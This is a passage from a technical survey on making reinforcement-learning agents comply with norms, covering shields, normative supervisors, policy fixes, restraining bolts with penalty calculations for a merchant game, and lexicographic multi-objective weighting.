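| Vegan, original supervisor | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegan, ASP version | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Vegetarian, original supervisor | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| Vegetarian, ASP version | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 |

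The supervisor prevented more than 97 percent of the forbidden meals and barely changed the share of games won. The vegan agent's score fell by 336 points, but about 325 of those points would have come from eating ghosts, so the ban barely affected the rest of its score. The ASP version ate fewer ghosts and cut the average running time from about 10 seconds to under 7. Hatschka and colleagues think it won fewer vegetarian games because it avoided eating ghosts even when that meant losing.

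A more complex set of norms forbids Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, forbids him to eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and requires him to stop for one move after eating any ghost. He ate 0.045 ghosts per game under these norms, and the running time didn't rise.

No version got the number of ghosts eaten down to zero in these tests. Sometimes Pac-Man and a ghost converge on a large pellet, and he eats the pellet and then the newly scared ghost before the supervisor can react. In other games, two scared ghosts corner him and every move means eating one of them, so blocking moves can't help.

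### The dead-end problem

Neufeld illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose planned route leads down a one-way street to a private road that it is not allowed to enter. A small version of this example shows what information a filter would need. At a junction J, the car can turn into a one-way lane or take a longer bypass. The lane has two stretches, L1 and L2, and ends at a gate G. Behind the gate, a private road leads straight to the destination. The norms forbid entering the private road and forbid reversing or stopping anywhere in the lane, including at the gate. A car that has learned only to arrive quickly takes the lane.

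A filter that checks only the next action allows the car to turn into the lane at J and drive on at L1 and L2, because none of these actions breaks a norm. At G the car can only enter the private road, reverse or stop, and each of these violates a norm. The lesser-evil procedure can pick the least serious violation, but the car could have avoided all of them by taking the bypass.

Now let the filter check k actions ahead and reject any plan that contains a violation.

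| Actions checked at J | Longest stretch of the lane route checked | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn | enters the lane |
| 2 | turn, drive to L2 | enters the lane |
| 3 | turn, drive to L2, drive to G | enters the lane |
| 4 | turn, drive to L2, drive to G, then any action | takes the bypass |

With k = 3, the filter detects the problem only at L1, where the car can no longer legally turn back. A fixed horizon therefore has to reach from the last way out to the violation, so a longer lane would need a larger k.

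The game used to compute a shield has no such horizon. The first round removes G, because every action there leads to a violation. The second removes L2, whose only legal action leads to G, and the third removes L1. The junction remains because the bypass is safe, so the shield blocks only the turn into the lane.

Both remedies need a model of the environment. The supervisor works without one because it reads only the labels of the current state, but a filter that looks ahead also needs a list of the states that can follow each action. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable, since which actions are safe depends on how the environment behaves. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses the case where no model exists at the start. Its method builds an approximate model during training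 and solves the safety game on that, so the shield can miss dangers that the agent hasn't yet met.

A model that allows for every possible event can also make the shield too strict. On the windy grid, where any walk to the upper-right corner carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation, an ordinary shield would never let the agent leave the start. Probabilistic shields tolerate small risks. For each available action, the method in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the highest probability of avoiding a violation over the next few steps, and blocks the action if this probability is below a threshold. The agent may leave the start if the threshold is 0.99, but not if it is 0.9999. For this kind of shield, the model must also include the probabilities of the dangerous events.

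### Fixing a policy after training

Sometimes a new norm is needed after the agent has finished learning. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining it with a new norm takes time, and the car may have to stay on the road meanwhile. They propose a policy fix, which changes the learned policy as little as possible while making it comply with the norm.

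In its strict form, a policy fix minimises the worst-case total penalty for future violations. If several policies tie, it picks the one closest to the agent's own ranking of actions in its Q-table. A utility-based form instead subtracts the penalties from the expected reward, so a large enough reward can justify a violation. Adam and Eiter used the utility-based form in their experiments because, under the strict form, an agent can get stuck when it has no way forward without a violation.

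An exact fix is extremely hard to compute, so the program looks only k actions ahead and only at the surroundings within a radius r. One part of it proposes plans, and another checks whether the plan avoids violations whatever the environment does. The agent carries out the first action or two and then plans again. Adam and Eiter point out that the normative supervisor corresponds to the case k = 1, so their tests also measure how much worse the supervisor does because it doesn't look further ahead.

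In one test, a game called Gardener, the agent crosses a maze and kills any plant it steps on. The new norm forbids killing. These are the results for mazes of 100 by 100 cells with 1,000 plants and r = 5, when the agent replans after every move.

| Method | Plants killed per run | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 11.2 | – |
| Fix with k = 1 | 6.0 | 0.27 s |
| Fix with k = 2 | 5.3 | 0.27 s |
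| Fix with k = 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 s |
| Fix with k = 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s |

Checking only the next move saved fewer than half of the plants, and looking six moves ahead saved about three quarters. The agent still killed some, either because the trap was more than six moves away or because reaching the target was worth the penalty.

Looking ahead takes more computation when other things in the environment also move. In mazes with frogs that hop at random, the program must check every way they might go. With r = 5, raising k from 1 to 6 increased the time per step from 0.4 to 6.5 seconds. The agent still killed 0.66 frogs per run at k = 6, compared with 1.12 at k = 1 and 2.80 with no fix. At k = 4, the results were nearly as good as at k = 6, and each step took less than a quarter of the time.

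In Pac-Man, which requires less foresight, looking one step ahead was almost enough. In a large maze with four ghosts, the unfixed agent ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81 percent of its games. Under the vegan norm with r = 5, it ate 0.09 ghosts per game at k = 1 and won 78 percent. Looking six steps ahead (k = 6) improved both compliance and winning, with 0.03 ghosts eaten per game and 88 percent of games won.

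Adam and Eiter also applied the method to a simulated network router that decides which data to keep in a small store. Two norms prohibited keeping low-priority news for too long and discarding government content too soon. In the busiest of five scenarios, violations for low-priority content fell from 2,352 to 128, while the number of requests the store could answer fell from 10 to 7. In another scenario, violations for high-priority content fell only from 95 to 88, because so much of it arrived that the router had to discard some.

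### The supervisor as a judge during training

An agent can also learn to avoid dead ends without a model if it receives feedback about violations during training. Neufeld had the supervisor judge actions during training instead of removing them. Whenever the agent takes an action that the prover can show to be forbidden, a punishment of −1 goes into a second Q-table, separate from the game's. The ordinary Q-learning update then carries the punishment back from the violation to the moves that led to it. In the lane example, the value of turning at J would fall after enough trips to the gate, but the car would have to commit the offences to learn this.

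Neufeld tested this on a Pac-Man board of five by three cells with one ghost, using 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. One norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under two further norms, eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. The supervisor could judge during training, filter during play, do both or do neither.

| Judge during training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
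|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With the filter alone, the agent never broke the norm but played badly, because it had learned to play when it could eat the ghost and had no way to revise its plan when the filter interrupted it. With the judge alone, the agent played well but still ate a ghost in about one in seven games. With both, the agent had a plan that suited the norm, and the filter caught its remaining mistakes. The advantage of combining them was much smaller in the full maze, where the filter alone had already done well.

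When every available action violates a norm, punishing all violations equally gives the agent no reason to prefer the action that breaks fewer norms. In the merchant game, one norm forbids entering dangerous areas, and another obliges a merchant who is attacked in one to negotiate by unloading his goods. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only after a violation. The path to the market forces the merchant through a dangerous area, where fighting and negotiating both receive a punishment of −1 because he violates the first norm either way. He therefore fights and keeps his goods. In 2024 Neufeld added a count of the norms each action breaks, which the agent uses to choose between actions with equal punishment. Fighting breaks two norms and negotiating breaks one, so the merchant negotiates.

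The same agent can also choose an action that a next-action filter would never allow. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant can avoid the second only by taking a path through two more. The trained agent enters the second area because one violation now is better than two later.

Calling a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld computed the prover's results in advance for every relevant combination of labels and actions. Building this table took about half a second for the merchant game. The table cut the time for 500 training runs from 733 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter can also use it during play.

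Training makes the norms harder to change. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat the blue ghost in the full maze, the agent with the filter did so immediately, eating 0.83 blue ghosts per game. The agent trained with the judge under the new norms kept avoiding both ghosts. Its state description recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour, so it couldn't learn to treat them differently. After Neufeld added a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ghosts per game.

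## Penalising violations in the reward

A shield treats a norm like the limits of a water tank, which the controller must never exceed. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that norms differ from such limits because people can violate them without any inconsistency. An overflow makes the statement "the tank never overflows" false, but a parking ban stays in force when a driver parks illegally, and the law may specify what the driver then owes. Governatori adds that an offender can sometimes compensate for a violation, which makes the outcome legal again, though less than ideal.

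On this view, a learning agent should be able to break a norm but should lose reward when it does. The normative supervisor can already work this way when it evaluates actions during training, but it needs a theorem prover to recognise violations. The method in this section uses automata instead. A temporal formula describes each violation, and the agent's reward falls by a fixed amount whenever the formula becomes true.

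### The restraining bolt

The method grew out of one that hands out rewards. In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that owners attach to a droid to limit what it does. De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed the name for a set of temporal formulas φ₁, …, φₙ with rewards r₁, …, rₙ. A program turns each formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to the agent's own, as in the product construction for the delivery robot. At each step, the agent collects its usual reward plus the reward for every formula that is true of the events so far:

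R′(q₁, …, qₙ, s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i whose automaton is in an accepting state after the step

Here qᵢ is the state of automaton i, and "accepting" means that the formula is true of the sequence read so far. Ordinary Q-learning then runs on the enlarged state.

The bolt can have sensors that the agent lacks. In one example, a robot at a cocktail party earns a reward for each delivery, but can't identify the guests or remember who has received what. The bolt's formula requires the robot to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. The bolt registers each guest's identity, age and items received, and passes only the automaton state and the reward to the robot. In a simulation with two guests, the robot took about a minute of training to find a policy that satisfied the formula.

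De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent never needs the bolt's sensor readings, assuming that the agent's state and the automaton states are enough to predict what the bolt will register next. This assumption held at the simulated party, where the guests sat in fixed places and the robot could learn which table must not get beer. If the guests walked around, the robot could not know that a guest was a minor until after it had served the drink.

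The bolt also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey, even after training. De Giacomo and colleagues note that a designer may ask for something the agent can't do. They don't specify how large the bolt's rewards should be, except to say that setting them requires knowing the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards.

### The merchant who waits

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed that the size of these rewards can be a serious problem when the formulas describe norms. In their test environment, the merchant game, bandits attack on the way from home to the market. The merchant can fight them, appease them by unloading the goods, or try to escape, which always fails in these experiments. The merchant is rewarded for extracting resources and for unloading them at the market, and punished for unloading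 them anywhere else. Without norms, the trained merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights every bandit.

The problem already appears on a small map with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. Extracting an item earns 50, and selling it at the market earns 100. For the ban on cutting wood, F(extract | at tree), the obvious compliance formula is

□(at tree → ¬extract)

The bolt pays r for every step at which the merchant complies. The merchant starts in the dangerous area and has three plausible plans. It can obey the norm, taking only the ore at step 2 and reaching the market at step 10. It can also cut the wood at step 4 and sell both items. Or it can stay where it is and keep trying to escape until, after 15 attempts, the damage ends the episode with a punishment of 50. With discount γ, the plans are worth:

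V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(cut wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(idle) = −50γ¹⁵ + r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴)

Obeying beats cutting wood only if the lost compliance reward, rγ⁴, is greater than what the wood brings in, 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14 for γ = 0.9

Idling collects the compliance reward for five more steps than obeying does. For obeying to be better anyway, r has to satisfy

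r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 59.99

No value of r can be both above 103.14 and below 59.99. When r is less than about 73.6, the merchant does best by cutting the wood, and when r is greater it does best by standing among the bandits. A different discount could help, since any r between 76.2 and 123.3 would work with γ = 0.8. But as Neufeld and colleagues point out, the designer may already have tuned γ to the merchant's main task.

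Now suppose the merchant gets nothing for complying and loses r when it cuts wood. The values become

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ ≈ 75.4

V(cut wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − rγ⁴ ≈ 143.0 − 0.656r

V(idle) = −50γ¹⁵ ≈ −10.3

The lower limit on r is still 103.14, but there is no longer an upper limit, so obeying is the best of the three plans for any penalty above 103.14.

| Plan | Reward of 50 per compliant step | Reward of 110 per compliant step | Penalty of 110 per violation |
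|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 401.0 | 791.8 | **75.4** |
| Cut wood | **435.9** | 787.3 | 70.9 |
| Idle | 386.8 | **863.2** | −10.3 |

Bold marks the best plan in each column. The two schemes differ by a constant r per step, since giving a reward of r for each compliant step is the same as giving r for every step and subtracting r for each violation. This constant would make no difference if all episodes had the same length. However, the merchant can choose how long its episode lasts, so a reward for every step encourages it to delay. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason in their experiments.

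The gap between 59.99 and 103.14 depends on the assumption that a violation stops the reward for only one step. The compliance formula stays false once the merchant has cut wood, so a bolt that applied it literally would give no reward for the rest of the trip. Any r above 22.0 would then deter the merchant from cutting wood, and values between 22.0 and 59.99 would work. However, if the bandits' damage never ended the episode, the upper limit would fall to 21.6 and the range would be empty again.

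De Giacomo and colleagues also describe giving the reward only once, when the episode ends. On this map, a single reward above about 194 would make the merchant obey, because idling would only delay it. However, a merchant that had already cut wood once would lose nothing more by cutting again. The fault therefore lies in rewarding compliance at every step. A penalty for each violation avoids that fault and still discourages violations after the first.

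In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) expect the original bolt's procrastination problem to also affect a method by Xiao, Li and Wang (2024), which trains neural networks to satisfy a temporal formula by rewarding compliance.

### Why the formula describes the violation

The version with penalties is the normative restraining bolt. It consists of pairs (ψᵢ, −rᵢ), where ψᵢ is a violation specification and rᵢ is a positive number. The penalty −rᵢ resembles the sanction in a 1958 proposal by the logician Alan Ross Anderson. He reduced "p is obligatory" to a statement without "ought", namely that necessarily, if p fails, a sanction follows.

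Something like this reduction is necessary because LTL has no formula that means "it is obligatory that p". Translating obligation as "always" and permission as "eventually" doesn't work, because a permission to park doesn't imply that anybody will ever park. The two pairs of concepts only share a structure, in that p is permitted when not-p is not obligatory, and p eventually happens when not-p does not always hold.

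Governatori tested this translation on a fictional privacy act with three rules:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the offence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The second rule excuses the first offence, but the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no right to collect medical information either. In the translation, the ban in the third rule becomes "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The company did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false, which makes the whole statement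 true despite the violation.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation is at fault and that LTL can sort the company's possible histories correctly. With "order" for a court order, their formulas are:

| History | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant (every offence excused) | ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroyed) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical) |
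| In violation | ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed))) |

Every history satisfies exactly one of these formulas, and the company's history satisfies the last.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni concluded that each side was right about a different question. They prove that no LTL formula can represent an obligation. Suppose a formula were true of exactly those histories that comply with the obligation to do p. Its negation would mean that p isn't obligatory, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it, and the negation would have to be true of every history. Both the formula and its negation would then be true of any history that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

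The proof requires the formula to behave like "ought" under negation. LTL can still describe which histories comply with a norm and which violate it, as Alechina and colleagues did, and the bolt needs only this description.

### Deadlines and exceptions

The designer can specify a violation by writing down what compliance requires and negating it. Neufeld and colleagues do this for three kinds of obligation, where β is the event that triggers the obligation and δ is a deadline.

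| Kind of obligation | Violation specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: α must be true whenever β is | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | No cutting wood at a tree: ◇(at tree ∧ extract) |
| Maintenance: from β until δ, α must stay true | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Headlights on from dusk to dawn: ◇(dusk ∧ (¬dawn U ¬lights)) |
| Achievement: after β, α must become true before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | From home to the market before sunset: ◇(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown)) |

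In the headlights formula, the part in brackets becomes true when the lights are off at some step and dawn hasn't broken at any earlier step. In the market formula, it becomes true when the sun goes down and the merchant hasn't been to the market at any earlier step, so arriving at the same step as sunset is too late.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the market norm with a penalty of 50. The trained merchant took a shorter, less profitable route than usual and arrived before sunset.

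The wood formula mentions an action, "extract", so its automaton has to read what the agent does as well as where it is. The original bolt reads only features of the world. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues tried using states alone, describing extraction as a change from "at a tree" to "at wood". This rules out too much, because a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell with loose wood makes the same change without cutting anything. The normative bolt therefore adds the chosen action to the labels.

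Permissions work as refunds. Suppose the merchant may cut wood if it isn't carrying any. The bolt then contains two entries:

(◇(at tree ∧ extract), −100)

(◇(at tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood), +100)

The first time the merchant cuts wood, both formulas become true, and the penalty and refund cancel out. The second time, it is already carrying wood, so only the penalty applies. In the experiment, the merchant cut wood once. The refund has to match the penalty, since a larger refund would reward the merchant for using its permission. Neufeld and colleagues note that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mimamsa also recognises permissions only as exceptions.

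### Repeated violations

Every violation specification begins with "eventually", so once it becomes true it stays true, and its automaton stays in a final state. Without some correction, the agent would receive the penalty at every later step, whatever it did, and would have no reason to avoid a second violation.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For an immediate or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state, ready for the next time the obligation applies. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. If a driver switches the headlights off for three steps during the night, the automaton goes back to "lights required" each time and registers three violations. If it returned to the initial state instead, it would lose the record that it is night, and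 the second and third steps would go unpenalised. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* builds these resets into the transition probabilities of the enlarged MDP.

The rule for maintenance obligations can miss violations when the trigger is a brief event. If the lights are off at the step when dusk falls, the automaton goes straight from "waiting for dusk" to the final state. The reset then sends it back to "waiting for dusk", so it doesn't detect violations for the rest of the night. A driver who never turns on the lights is penalised once, while one who turns them on at dusk and off a step later is penalised at every step until dawn. The designer can avoid this by using a trigger that lasts, such as "dark". The merchant experiments of 2024 and 2025 don't include a maintenance obligation, so they don't test this case.

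### What to do after breaking a norm

In 1984, James Forrester published a classic example of a contrary-to-duty obligation, the "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to kill gently. Such obligations are a difficult test for any system meant to express all its norms in one formula.

The "pacifist" merchant has the same pair of norms as the merchant that the normative supervisor judged: F(at danger) and, in case of an attack, O(unload | at danger ∧ attack). A designer who wants the merchant to comply with both might join the two compliance formulas:

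□¬(at danger) ∧ □((at danger ∧ attack) → unload)

The second half of this formula is redundant. It can be false only at a step when the merchant is in danger, and at such a step the first half is already false. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to □¬(at danger), with no duty to unload. A merchant that must pass through danger makes the formula false whether it fights or unloads, so the formula gives it no reason to unload.

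The designer could settle for weak compliance, which excuses a violation if the agent fulfils the duty that arises from it. Then the first norm loses its effect instead, because any merchant who unloads when attacked complies weakly, however many dangerous areas it enters. Neufeld and colleagues derived formulas for both full and weak compliance in the merchant game. Full compliance would keep the merchant at home, since the only way out led through a dangerous area. Under weak compliance, the best route led through both dangerous areas, though the merchant could have avoided one of them.

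Weak compliance is appropriate for the privacy act, which treats destroying the data as a remedy, but wrong for murder, because killing gently doesn't remedy the killing.

The normative restraining bolt keeps the two norms apart and gives each its own penalty:

(◇(at danger), −5)

(◇(at danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), −120)

| Behaviour at a step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Stays out of the dangerous area | 0 |
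| Is attacked there and unloads its goods | 5 |
| Is attacked there and fights | 125 |

The merchant can now do better or worse after it has broken the first norm. Neufeld and colleagues set up the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market and couldn't avoid the first dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it unloaded its goods there. It later took a safe route instead of crossing a second dangerous area with more resources beyond it. Without the resets, it would have entered the second area, because it would have been penalised for danger ever since the first.

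The main norm has the smaller penalty because the penalties reflect how much the agent gains by breaking each norm, not how serious the violation is. Unloading means giving up goods that would each earn 100 at the market, so the merchant will only do it if the penalty for not unloading is large. The merchant gives up much less by avoiding the second dangerous area.

### Choosing the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues found the numbers 5 and 120 by trial and error, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Tulcan, one of these researchers, repeats the point in the thesis *Built to Behave* (2026).

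Trial and error is hard to avoid because the right penalty depends on the environment. The threshold of 103.14 on the small map is 50 + 100γ⁶, which is what the wood is worth when it is cut, since it brings 50 at once and 100 at the market six steps later. If the market were two steps closer to the tree, the threshold would rise to 50 + 100γ⁴, or 115.6, and a penalty of 110, which is enough on the original map, would no longer stop the merchant. To calculate the penalty in advance, the designer has to know the prices and distances, but Q-learning is supposed to work without that knowledge.

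Setting a very large penalty as a precaution can also stop the agent from pursuing its goal when outcomes are uncertain. On the windy grid, where walking to the permitted goal carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation, a penalty of 10,000 would keep the agent at the start forever. If two norms conflict, the relative size of their penalties determines which one the agent breaks, so raising one penalty can increase violations of the other.

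Later work replaces the hand-picked penalties in two ways. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts* computes the smallest sufficient penalties from a priority order over the norms. For the pacifist merchant, these are 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for refusing to unload, so the hand-picked values were each a little over 1.7 times as large as necessary. Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 paper, which extends the bolt to deep learning, instead uses a search program that tries many penalties and scores the resulting behaviour. In the merchant game, the search produced different penalties from the computed ones, but the merchant learned the same policy.

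## Ranking norms above the reward

The designer of the pacifist merchant wanted it to keep the norms as well as it could and, within that limit, make as much profit as it could. The penalties were only a means to this end. The reading closest to the 2017 wording makes this ranking itself the goal, which is to minimise violations first and then maximise reward. The order is lexicographic, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

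To follow this rule, a program needs a way to count violations when norms conflict. Ordinary Q-learning maximises a single number, so it also needs a way to respect a ranking.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

Suppose a vacuum-cleaning robot has the norm □(rooms clean) and shares its rooms with a person who keeps making messes. No policy can keep the rooms clean at every step, so every policy satisfies the formula with probability zero. An objective that only maximises this probability therefore ranks daily cleaning no higher than letting the battery run out.

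Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, solve this by letting the robot suspend a norm for a step at a cost. Each norm is a pair of a temporal formula and a weight w. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though the step had not happened, and the robot pays w. The robot minimises

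E[ Σ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ suspᵢ(t) ]

where suspᵢ(t) is 1 if it suspends norm i at step t and 0 otherwise. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, describes the same cost without automata. It is the discounted size of the smallest set of steps that one would have to cut from the history for the rest to satisfy the formula.

The planner runs the automata for all the norms alongside a model of the environment. It looks for groups of states where the robot can stay forever while satisfying every formula on the steps that count. It then computes how to reach such a group and remain there with the lowest penalty, and lists the actions in each state that achieve this. A separate learner can then maximise reward by choosing only among those actions, which is almost exactly the 2017 proposal.

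Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum robot with up to four norms. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting a person who is talking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for preventing injuries to people. The discount factor was 0.99.

| Situation | Cost of vacuuming at once | Cost of the alternative | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
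| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries up in three steps | 200 | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97 | Waits |
| Broken glass that injures anyone who enters, with no way to warn the person | 200 | Leave it for one step: 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 | Vacuums |
| Broken glass, and a person in the next room who may be on the phone | 200 | Warn the person and leave the glass: 3.96 + 100 = 103.96 | Warns |

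In the second case, 0.125 is the chance that the person walks in during the next step. In the third, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The glass then stays on the floor forever, for a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

That last choice depends on the discount. With a discount of 0.999, leaving the floor dirty forever would carry a total penalty of 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to remove the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

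The example also shows that the norms are not strictly ranked among themselves, since enough dirty floor can outweigh damage to the robot. Only the priority of the norms over the reward is strict. The scenarios don't test that priority, because cleaning is itself a norm and the robot has no separate reward. The designer has to supply the norms' weights, although Kasenberg describes a method for inferring them from observed behaviour.

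### The smallest sufficient weight

Q-learning can follow a ranking if the penalty for violations is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, ask how large the penalty must be. Their task, which they call "ethical embedding", is to find a weight for the ethical rewards such that every policy that maximises the weighted sum also puts ethics first.

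For a single norm, the answer is a ratio. Let π* be the policy that the ranking puts first, V(π) the expected discounted reward of a policy π, and N(π) its expected discounted number of violations. The weight has to exceed

max over π of [V(π) − V(π*)] / [N(π) − N(π*)]

where π runs over the policies with more violations than π*. The ratio is the extra reward that a policy earns per extra violation. On the three-by-three grid, where the one violation is discounted to 0.9, the ratio is (9 − 4.37)/0.9 ≈ 5.14, the threshold found earlier. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there is always a largest ratio and therefore a sufficient weight.

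Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a game about civility in which an agent finds garbage blocking its way. The agent receives 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Throwing the garbage at another agent brings an ethical penalty of 10, and pushing the garbage into a bin brings an ethical reward of 10. The weight w multiplies both the ethical penalty and the ethical reward.

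| Policy | Own reward | Ethical penalty | Ethical reward | Weighted total | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 4.67 − 10w | w < 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.24 < w < 0.7 |
| Pushes the garbage into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | w > 0.7 |

The algorithm first computes the policies that are best for some weight w, which are the three in the table. It then picks the ethical one and solves the inequalities for w. With w just above 0.7, an agent using ordinary Q-learning learned to take the garbage to the bin.

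A weight of 0.25 would have been enough to make the agent keep the norm. The higher weight makes it also do a good deed that no norm requires, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical policy as one that avoids violations and does as much good as possible. The good deed lowers the agent's own reward by 1.68. A designer who only wants the norms kept can leave out the ethical reward.

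The weight needed also depends on which states the agent may start from. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the algorithm to a simulated dilemma with a penalty for pushing people and a reward for rescuing them. A weight of 0.53 was enough for ethical behaviour when every episode began in the same state, but guaranteeing it from every state required a weight of 3.56.

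With several norms, the designer needs several weights. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a ranked list of values. The agent's own goal, called "achievement", is one of these values and can have any rank except first. For a self-driving car, safety could therefore rank above reaching the destination, and reaching the destination above comfort. In the journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), the car's behaviour changes with the ranking.

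The 2023 paper proves that in any finite environment, the rewards can be weighted so that the top-ranked policy is also the best one under those weights. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result about ranking all policies, because the weights only have to get the top of the ranking right. The table shows an example from the 2023 paper with a single state and four actions. It lists the actions in lexicographic order and the rewards in order of importance. The column with equal weights is not from the paper.

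| Action | Rewards for the three values | Total with weights 4, 3, 1 | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 3 | 47 | 15 |
| B | 8, 1, −2 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 2, 5, 3 | 26 | 10 |
| D | −1, 5, 4 | 15 | 8 |

Both sets of weights make A the best action. But with equal weights, B falls from second place to last, so an agent that had not yet discovered A would settle on C.

### Ordered restraining bolts

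These embedding methods need someone to write the ethical rewards by hand. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* derives them from violation specifications instead. An ordered normative restraining bolt consists of a labelling function, a list of violation specifications and a strict order of importance among them. A program computes the penalties, so the bolt doesn't include them.

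Each norm becomes a separate objective, which gives the agent −1 whenever it violates that norm and 0 otherwise. The agent's ordinary reward is one more objective. Let Vᵢ(s) be the expected discounted total for norm i from state s, with norm 1 the most important. The target policy is defined by elimination:

Π₁ = all policies

Πᵢ₊₁ = the policies in Πᵢ with the highest Vᵢ(s) in every state s

With N norms, the "prioritized compliance policies" are those left after N rounds of selection. The first round keeps the policies that violate the most important norm least, the second keeps those among them that violate the next norm least, and so on. The ordinary reward isn't part of this definition, but it is part of the weighted sum the agent maximises, r₁V₁ + … + r_N V_N + V, where V is the expected discounted reward. The remaining policies do equally well on every norm, so their sums can differ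 only in V.

To find the penalties r₁, …, r_N, the program computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Suppose three policies break a norm zero, one and two times and earn rewards of 0, 4 and 10. With a penalty of w per violation, their totals are 0, 4 − w and 10 − 2w. The middle policy beats the first only if w is below 4, and beats the third only if w is above 6, so no value of w makes it the best of the three. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that a designer who tries one fixed set of weights after another can only find policies on the hull, so a compromise like the middle policy may be out of reach. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the lexicographic target is always on the hull.

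The program uses convex hull value iteration, which works out the values of all these policies together from a model of the environment. It then selects the target policy π* and solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

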